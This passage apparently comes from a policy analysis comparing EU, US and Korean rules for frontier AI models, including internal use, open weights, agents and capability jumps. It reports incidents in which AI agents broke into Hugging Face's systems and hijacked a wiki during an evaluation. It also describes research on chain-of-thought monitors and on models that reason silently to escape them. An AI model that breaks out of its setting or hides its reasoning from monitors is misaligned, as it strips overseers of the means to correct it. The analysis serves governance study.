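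These routes all concern AI systems. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo replies that leading companies rarely use a model on its own, because employees reach it through software that gives it tools and permissions. The model is then part of a system, and under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market when its provider has built it into its own system.

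Pistillo also reads the Act's research exemptions narrowly. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. On his reading, this exemption ends when the company starts using the system internally. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes this from research aimed at products. Pistillo also draws on EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work on a laboratory scale. A model that simulates how a fruit fly moves could qualify, but one that helps build the company's next commercial model could not.

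Apollo Research acknowledges that the question remains open, whereas California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Pistillo's argument has two weak points: the step from systems to models depends on a recital, and every route requires some connection to the EU. A company that kept a model, its users and its output entirely in California might have no duties under the Act, however dangerous the model was.

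The question became urgent in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had done so during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's later technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

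In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the German think tank cep argues that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of models already on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident, but companies can also report incidents voluntarily.

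The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes real-world testing when the model escapes. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use like that in these tests might count as placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The Commission has since asked OpenAI for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

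Whether OpenAI had duties for the research model depends largely on how the company was using it before the test. If employees were already using it for their work, it would count as deployed under Pistillo's reading, and the testing exemption would no longer apply. If it had only ever been under evaluation, Küsters has the better argument. Nobody supplied the model to a customer, so its escape didn't place it on the market in any ordinary sense. If the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for it whatever the research model's status.

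The rules could also cover the research model because the Commission takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, which includes everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run. If the research model shared its pre-training with a released model, the Commission could regard it as a version of a model already on the market. This reasoning wouldn't apply if the company had trained the research model from scratch.

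A company that plans to sell a systemic-risk model therefore has duties while it is still training it, but may have none for an equally capable model that it keeps for itself. This difference is hard to justify when either model could break into another company's computers. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A similar duty to report serious incidents during AI testing would address the most urgent problem without applying all of Chapter V to every experiment.

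Even a clear rule on testing would not settle how the Code applies to some incidents. OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German wiki, and the company filed an incident report with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's reporting deadlines clearly applied.

### Models that anyone can download

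An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. The Act's exemption covers only those released under a free and open-source licence. It lifts the two documentation duties, and providers based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Legislators reasoned that openness helps research and already gives outsiders much of the information that the documentation would contain. But published parameters may reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

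Under the European Commission's guidelines, the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, although it may include proportionate safety restrictions. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, as does a clause that requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. The provider can't charge for the model indirectly either, for instance by requiring users to buy support. It can sell optional services, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The provider of a model that is free to download can therefore still have all the documentation duties.

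Systemic-risk models lose the exemption, so a company that publishes one has the same duties as a company that sells access through an API. This makes sense, because somebody could misuse either model. But the duties are harder to carry out once people have copies. If the provider of a closed model discovers a dangerous ability, it can add a filter, block a customer or switch the model off. The provider of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its page, but the copies on other people's computers keep working, and those people can remove the safeguards without anyone else knowing.

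Publishing a model's parameters is practically irreversible. A provider that follows the Code of Practice must be ready to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks prove unacceptable, but with an open-weight model it can do this effectively only before release. Its risk assessment must therefore allow for everything people might later do to the model, including cheap fine-tuning.

Regulators have already had trouble with downloadable models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model, including from Hugging Face, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The Act requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact, but the representative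 has no control over downloaded copies.

A foreign developer can also clearly prohibit the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If it supplies the model to a software firm outside Europe, and that firm sells a system containing the model in the EU anyway, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider. A small firm could then have to carry out a full safety assessment of a systemic-risk model that it didn't train and can't fully inspect. Critics of the 2021 proposal objected to a similar unfairness.

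CEPS proposes to put duties on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, because model files pass through them. The Commission currently treats whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider, not the platform that hosts it. Platforms are attractive to regulate because there are few large ones and they are easier to identify than the people who download from them.

CEPS does not specify the duties, and the case for the proposal depends on them. Requiring platforms to assess every model would be unworkable. Williams and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face alone, and the platform knows less about most of them than their developers do. A more practical rule would require platforms to check that a systemic-risk model has an identifiable provider, and to remove the model when the AI Office orders it. Software can recognize exact copies of a banned file but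 could miss compressed or retrained versions.

Even this narrower duty would not stop a determined attacker, since CEPS itself observes that files spread through mirror sites and torrents in many countries. The duty would mainly affect ordinary companies, which prefer a convenient and reputable source, and so would keep a dangerous model out of some products. CEPS estimated in June 2026 that open models reach the abilities of the leading closed ones after about six months. By lengthening that delay even slightly, the duty could also help software companies fix flaws before attackers find them.

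The main drawback is that platforms would delete too much if they faced penalties for hosting the wrong model but none for deleting a harmless one. This would hurt researchers such as Bone and colleagues, who needed several versions of open models to trace the source of hiring bias. A duty to remove specific systemic-risk models when officials order it seems justified despite this drawback, but a general duty to screen uploads does not.

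### Agents and the software around a model

An AI agent is a system in which a model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, gives the model the result of each step, stores notes for later and may run several copies at once. This software can make the model far more capable without changing its parameters.

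A firm that builds an agent this way uses no training compute, so it never becomes the model's provider under the one-third indicator, however much capability the scaffolding adds. It is the provider of an AI system, and its duties depend mainly on the system's intended purpose. If the software firm lets its recruitment tool search the web for information about applicants and reject them automatically, the tool is still a high-risk system and the firm has to assess the new functions. The provider of an agent sold for general office work may have few duties, even if the agent can run code and log in to other companies' services.

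The model's original provider keeps its duties, because Recital 97 also applies the model-level rules to models inside AI systems. But the provider has to assess its model before anyone has built most of the agents that will use it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring realistic tests, which can include giving the model tools. Williams and colleagues also mention adding buffers to safety assessments to allow for later improvements by other developers.

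It is hard to know how large a buffer should be. In the earlier virology example, the company released a model that scored 47 percent, below the 50 percent at which it required stronger safeguards. Suppose another firm then builds better research tools around the model. If the tools add 5 points, the model scores 52 percent, and the company would have required the safeguards had it known. If they add 15 points, the model scores 62 percent, which is above the company's 60 percent limit. Neither firm has retrained the model, and the one that built the tools may not know about the test.

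The model company could discover this when it next updates its Model Report, up to six months later. But the report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety case would no longer hold, and better scaffolding is an obvious one. The company could therefore plan to repeat the virology test whenever a widely used new tool appears, instead of waiting for the next update.

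Williams and colleagues count firms that add scaffolding as downstream developers, so the test they propose could also apply to agents. It would cover a firm that had reason to believe its tools made a regulated model much more capable in a dangerous field. That test suits agents better than a compute threshold does, but many firms lack the expertise to measure the improvement, and the model's provider can often measure it better. If the agent reaches the model through an API, the provider can also monitor what the agent does and cut off its access. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, only the firm can do either. The case for giving downstream developers safety duties is therefore strongest for powerful agents built on open-weight models.

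## Versions of model-level rules outside the European Union

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, the same month the AI Act came into force. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down every copy under their control. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. A firm that modified such a model would have taken over these duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million on the changes. The original developer would have remained responsible for smaller modifications.

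According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill also put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. The shutdown requirement was among its most controversial provisions, and later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left it out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he objected to sorting models by size and cost, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous and the public would have a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

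These two objections call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, legislators need a better test of capability, but if danger depends on the setting, they need use-level rules, which do little about misuse by individuals. Newsom did not insist on either remedy. A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and takes no more account of use than SB 1047 did, but requires far less of developers. The burden of the first bill therefore probably mattered more than how it sorted models. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills have failed and those that match what companies already do have become law.

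### What the American texts require

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. They took it from the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft they had released in June.

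All four texts apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

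The texts differ more in which companies have the full duties, and in audits, deadlines and penalties.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | Signed in July 2026 | Not passed |
| Company test for the fuller duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion |
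| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation for each day it continues; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The central duty is to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large developer must explain which thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, describing the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found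 that the June draft took most of these duties from the state laws, and the FRONTIER Act keeps them.

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer and must publish the model reports and report incidents. A large frontier developer also meets the company test in the table, and must publish a framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It must also have a licensed verifier judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

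The lowest tier may be wider than the sponsors intended. The bill adds the compute used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If the software firm in the recruitment example spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the bill, read literally, could make the firm a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's one-third indicator, the same firm would normally have no provider duties.

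The state laws and the federal bill also define incidents differently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury, whereas the June draft did not. The FRONTIER Act likewise counts any loss of control of a frontier model. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under the state definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would probably have had to report it within 72 hours. The bill expressly covers internal use, so it would have applied even though one of the models was unreleased. Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

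### How these rules differ from Europe's

CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The model with 405 billion parameters, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold for systemic risk but well below the American one. The European Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess large-scale manipulation and to look for risks to fundamental rights. In the recruitment example, none of the four American texts gives the model company any duty concerning age bias, however many employers use the model, because their definitions of catastrophic risk don't cover biased hiring. They also don't give the software firm a right to the technical information it needs, although the public model reports may contain some of it.

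The European and American approaches are closer in how they judge catastrophic risk, since both leave most of the content of a safety framework to the company. They differ mainly in who sees the framework. In Europe, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the full Model Report, while the public may get only a summary or nothing. The American laws require companies to publish their frameworks, with redactions, so journalists and competitors can compare companies' promises.

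Requiring a company to publish a framework does little if the company commits to very little in it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its risk management only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. A duty to follow one's own framework can even discourage detailed commitments, because a company can violate only the commitments it makes.

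SB 315 adds an annual audit, but an auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework will find little to criticize. Bullock also expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient, because the companies choose and pay them and the law sets only general standards for their work. Elsewhere, CSIS reports, earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required companies to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement from both.

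The FRONTIER Act goes further for very large developers by defining how much mitigation is enough. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Unlike the state laws, this gives a verifier a reason to reject a framework that a company follows perfectly. But the standard is difficult to apply, because verifiers would face the same lack of data on biological risk as the AI Office, and a company could claim enormous benefits from medical research to justify a considerable risk.

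American penalties for breaking the ordinary duties are also smaller for the largest companies. A provider with annual turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation of the publication, reporting or audit duties would have to continue for 600 days to draw a penalty that large. The bill reserves its highest civil penalty, up to $10 million a day, for a company that defies an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model.

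### Regulating the company instead of the model

The American laws impose their fuller duties only on companies that meet both a model test and a company test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose relying mainly on a company test. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development.

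Part of their reasoning is that the methods for making models capable change quickly. A threshold for models is based on a particular method. Once developers find another, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, the threshold covers the wrong models and legislators have to revise it. A threshold for spending depends less on the method, because the companies with the most money are likely to adopt whatever works.

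Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it guards its research, what it lets unreleased models do and whether managers listen to safety staff. These are not properties of any one model, but a rule for companies can cover them without regulators having to decide whether a new version counts as a separate model or whether the company has placed it on the market. Such a rule also spares start-ups, which Newsom's critics and supporters both wanted to protect.

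The obvious objection is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $500 million to train at first, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, roughly in line with past efficiency gains. After three years it would cost about $19 million, a sum far too small to single out giant companies. Distillation could bring the cost down sooner. Some dangerous models may never be expensive, judging by the protein-design model ESM3.

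Supporters can reply that the largest companies will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so regulators would learn about it from them and have some time to prepare before smaller firms catch up. This is a good reply when progress comes mainly from larger training runs, but it fails if a small team discovers a much better training method or works in a neglected field such as biology. It also depends on regulators using the time. CEPS estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months, so regulators could have as little as that to prepare.

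Requiring a company to pass both tests covers fewer companies than either test would alone. The table applies the rules to three hypothetical companies. The monetary figures cover the past three years, and the European column assumes that the company places its model on the EU market.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | EU presumption of systemic risk | "Large" under SB 53 | "Large" under the FRONTIER Act |
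|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with $30 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up with $200 million in revenue each year and $4 billion in AI spending | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Industrial group with $60 billion in revenue and $5 billion in AI spending | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |

The federal bill's spending test improves on the states' revenue test because it covers the start-up in the second row, which is investing heavily before it earns much. But the bill also sets a minimum for revenue, so the research lab in the first row is exempt from the framework and the audit even though it has spent $3 billion. If the lab keeps its model in-house, it does not have to publish a model report either, and its main regular duty is to report incidents. The exception is hard to defend, since a company in this position may have unusually powerful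 models and little outside scrutiny.

A law could instead apply to the very largest companies, whatever they train, and to any other developer whose model has a specified dangerous ability. This would meet the objection about small firms. It would also bring back the problem of measuring abilities, but only for models not covered by compute or spending thresholds.

### Which state laws a federal rule would override

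Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with a federal law. Technology companies have sought this for years, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for it with an estimate that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which is a lot for a software firm to follow, but very few of them deal with catastrophic risk. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a developer can meet most of their requirements with one framework.

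Bullock argues more convincingly for federal law on the grounds that a state can't match the federal government's expertise or its ability to write and enforce detailed technical rules. But this only justifies adding a federal law. Removing the state laws as well would leave the public worse protected if the federal agency turned out to be uninterested, and Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

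In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The more modest June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Bullock quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment and enforced general laws not specifically about AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the sponsors wanted to give the federal government time to set up its own testing and oversight system.

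The draft therefore used the distinction between model-level and use-level rules to divide federal from state power. Some laws would have been easy to classify. A state law requiring employers to check their hiring tools for age bias regulates use, and one requiring the model company to test for bias before release regulates development. A state law prohibiting companies from selling hiring tools that disfavor older applicants would have been harder to classify, because it regulates a sale but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty with chatbot laws, which may appear to regulate a service offered to the public but require changes to how a developer designs or trains the model.

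Updates also make the distinction less clear. A developer may retrain a model that is already on sale, and the draft does not settle clearly whether this counts as developing a new model or changing one already deployed.

Some commentators thought the draft would override only the three frontier laws. Bullock would have accepted that in exchange for a federal framework, but he doubted that a court would read the draft so narrowly, because no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating". He considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

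The FRONTIER Act mostly abandons the line and instead overrides state laws by subject. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft, it sets no expiry date. States could still protect children, for example, or regulate government purchases of AI. According to Trahan's office, this narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had worried about the June draft.

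One exception keeps the old distinction between regulating use and regulating development. States may regulate the use or deployment of AI systems if they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The distinction matters less than before, because a state law outside the three areas needs no exception. A ban on discriminatory hiring tools would therefore probably survive, even if it forced a company to retrain its model.

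The bill's new wording leaves unclear whether an obligation is "new" if a state adopted it before the federal law, and so what would happen to SB 53. The clause on incident reporting also refers to incidents involving any AI model, not only a frontier model, so it could stop a state from requiring reports from the developer of a small but dangerous biological model, who would have no federal duty to report either.

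On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum. More protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast, but she has not yet published the full text. The timing reflects the elections earlier that month, in which Democrats won the House. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Trahan was still urging one of those committees to take it up, as Whitford reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

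A federal minimum would remove the risk that Congress replaces working state laws with a weak federal one. It would also give companies less of what they wanted from a federal law, because any state could still add rules. Bullock was willing to accept a compromise in which federal rules replace only the state rules on the same subjects. This might attract more industry support, but it would make the public depend on one agency.

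### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines use-level and model-level rules in one statute, as the EU's does. The use-level rules apply to companies that offer "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, lending and hiring. The model-level rules cover the safety of AI trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of the same order of magnitude as in the American laws. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

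Korean legislators attached this threshold to AI systems rather than models, but only a few developers can afford so much training compute, so the rule would cover much the same companies as one for models. The safety duties are not limited to catastrophic risks and have no revenue test. The penalties are very light. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

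## Why rules written in advance can fail when capabilities jump

The European, American and Korean laws all set out in advance which models need attention and, in part, what their developers must do. Legislators based these rules on the models they knew about. How long the rules remain sensible depends on both how fast and how smoothly capabilities advance.

### Steady progress, jumps and danger lines

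In the earlier virology example, a score of 50 percent triggers stronger safeguards. Suppose the company has released a model every six months, and the last three scored 37, 42 and 47 percent. The company can expect the next model to score about 52, crossing the threshold through steady progress. If it scores 70 instead, that is a capability jump, an advance much larger than the earlier trend predicted. A jump can also happen below the threshold. If scores had been rising by 5 points at a time and then rose from 10 to 30 percent, that would be a jump, but the company would not need the stronger safeguards.

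Steady progress, the crossing of a danger line, and a sudden jump in capabilities call for different rules. Legislators can plan for steady progress with a schedule, such as a compute threshold that falls by a fixed proportion each year. If they know where a danger line is, they can require tests as models approach it. A jump makes the schedule wrong and can take a model past the danger line before the next test.

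### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in capability before the European Parliament wrote its rules for foundation models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than guessing, and performance rose sharply above that size. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

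Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how capabilities are measured. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, all-or-nothing scores jump sharply, while underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, improve smoothly and predictably.

A model's success rate on a task can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Somebody who counted only completed tasks would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise.

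*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a yes-or-no measure but gradual on a finer one. Regulators don't need to settle that question. An attacker needs every step to work, so the yes-or-no measure is often closer to the harm, and a danger can appear quickly even if the skill grew slowly. Regulators can still use the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, because success on the separate steps may give early warning.

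That helps only with dangers somebody has already identified and broken into steps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes language models as highly predictable in that they improve with scale, but highly unpredictable in that nobody can determine in advance which abilities will appear or when.

### What the 2026 cyber results show

More recent evidence mostly concerns change over time. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index of general capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. The rise since 2024 has followed a straight line, so progress has been fast but steady.

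Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that when reasoning models arrived, three of four capability measures jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

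Cyber capability has been harder to forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first estimate implies tasks 8 times as long, and the second 34 times as long. A legislator who had planned around the November estimate would have needed to change the plan within three months.

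Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. This crossed a danger threshold, though a modest one, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts.

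Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides the best evidence that Mythos was also a jump above trend. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw in software.

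The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, so the surge may partly reflect spending. In curl, which is unusually well audited, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

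The lead in exploiting flaws also has less dramatic possible explanations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the model's coding results might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on other measures, or that it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. A very large training run would bring future progress forward, so slower progress might follow. That would reassure a legislator planning for 2030, but a regulator would still have had seven months less to prepare.

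In December 2026, two newer OpenAI models took control of a simulated network that had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zorz also notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

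The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The result shows a step change in what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model, but it is weaker evidence of a jump above trend. The test was new and recorded only success or failure, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have failed by one step or by twenty.

### Models that reason out of sight

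If a model is hard to predict, developers can watch what it does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a second AI model reviews the first model's actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. The developer can then stop the first model before it causes harm.

A monitor can catch much more sabotage when it can read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test in which GPT-6 Astra acted as the monitor. With false alarms held to 1.5 percent, it caught 99 percent of the sabotage when it could read both reasoning and actions, but 54 percent when it could read the actions alone.

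This source of information is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), released for AISI on 2 December 2026, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI had seen signs of this in GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning and had greater control over what appeared in that reasoning.

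AISI had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode, so the general decline was not a surprise. But Astra's ability to reason silently far exceeded an explicit forecast. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that by 2028 models working without written reasoning might succeed half the time at tasks that take a person more than 7 minutes. In September they estimated that Astra could do the same with tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

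The estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the researchers had to add ten imaginary harder ones and assume it would fail them all. But even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028, so this looks like a jump above the trend. It is harder to say whether the jump crossed a dangerous threshold, and readers of the study disagreed about how much silent reasoning a model would need to evade a competent monitor.

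### Four ways a rule can fail

A rule written in advance can miss a new danger. AISI tested a version of Mythos that could not complete AISI's second simulated network, and then a later version of the same model that completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A rule that required testing each new model only once would have missed this improvement. A rule based on training compute can also miss dangers, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less compute.

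Rules can also fail in the opposite way, by burdening harmless models. This can happen when legislators react to a jump in capabilities. If they responded to Mythos by putting safety duties on every model that writes good code, the duties would cover many ordinary programming assistants that cannot break into a network.

A rule can also measure the wrong thing, even if it covers the right models. AISI's main set of cyber tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task. Without this limit, success rates were too high to calculate the length of task that models could manage. If a law had adopted these tasks as its official test, Mythos and a far more dangerous successor could both have received top marks, leaving a regulator unable to tell them apart.

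False assurance occurs when people become less careful because a model has met the requirements. Suppose a company considers the risk of losing control of its agents acceptable because a monitor reads their reasoning. Its next model can plan without writing anything down. The company still runs the monitor and follows its safety framework, so its records look as good as before. If it also gives the new agents more access because the monitor has found nothing wrong, the monitor has made the company less safe.

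As with the compute threshold, providers have a reason to complain when a rule burdens them but not when it fails to cover a danger. A company that relies on a weakened safeguard may not know it has weakened. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule needs changing, and they will tend to come from providers who want it loosened.

Part of the AI Act's treatment of cyber risk held up when capabilities jumped. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that Recital 110 had named offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, almost two years before Mythos appeared. Article 55 also requires state-of-the-art evaluation without naming a test. Rules that rely on a fixed number, a particular test or a set interval between assessments are more likely to fail after such advances than rules that describe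 the danger in general terms.

### Why law falls behind technology

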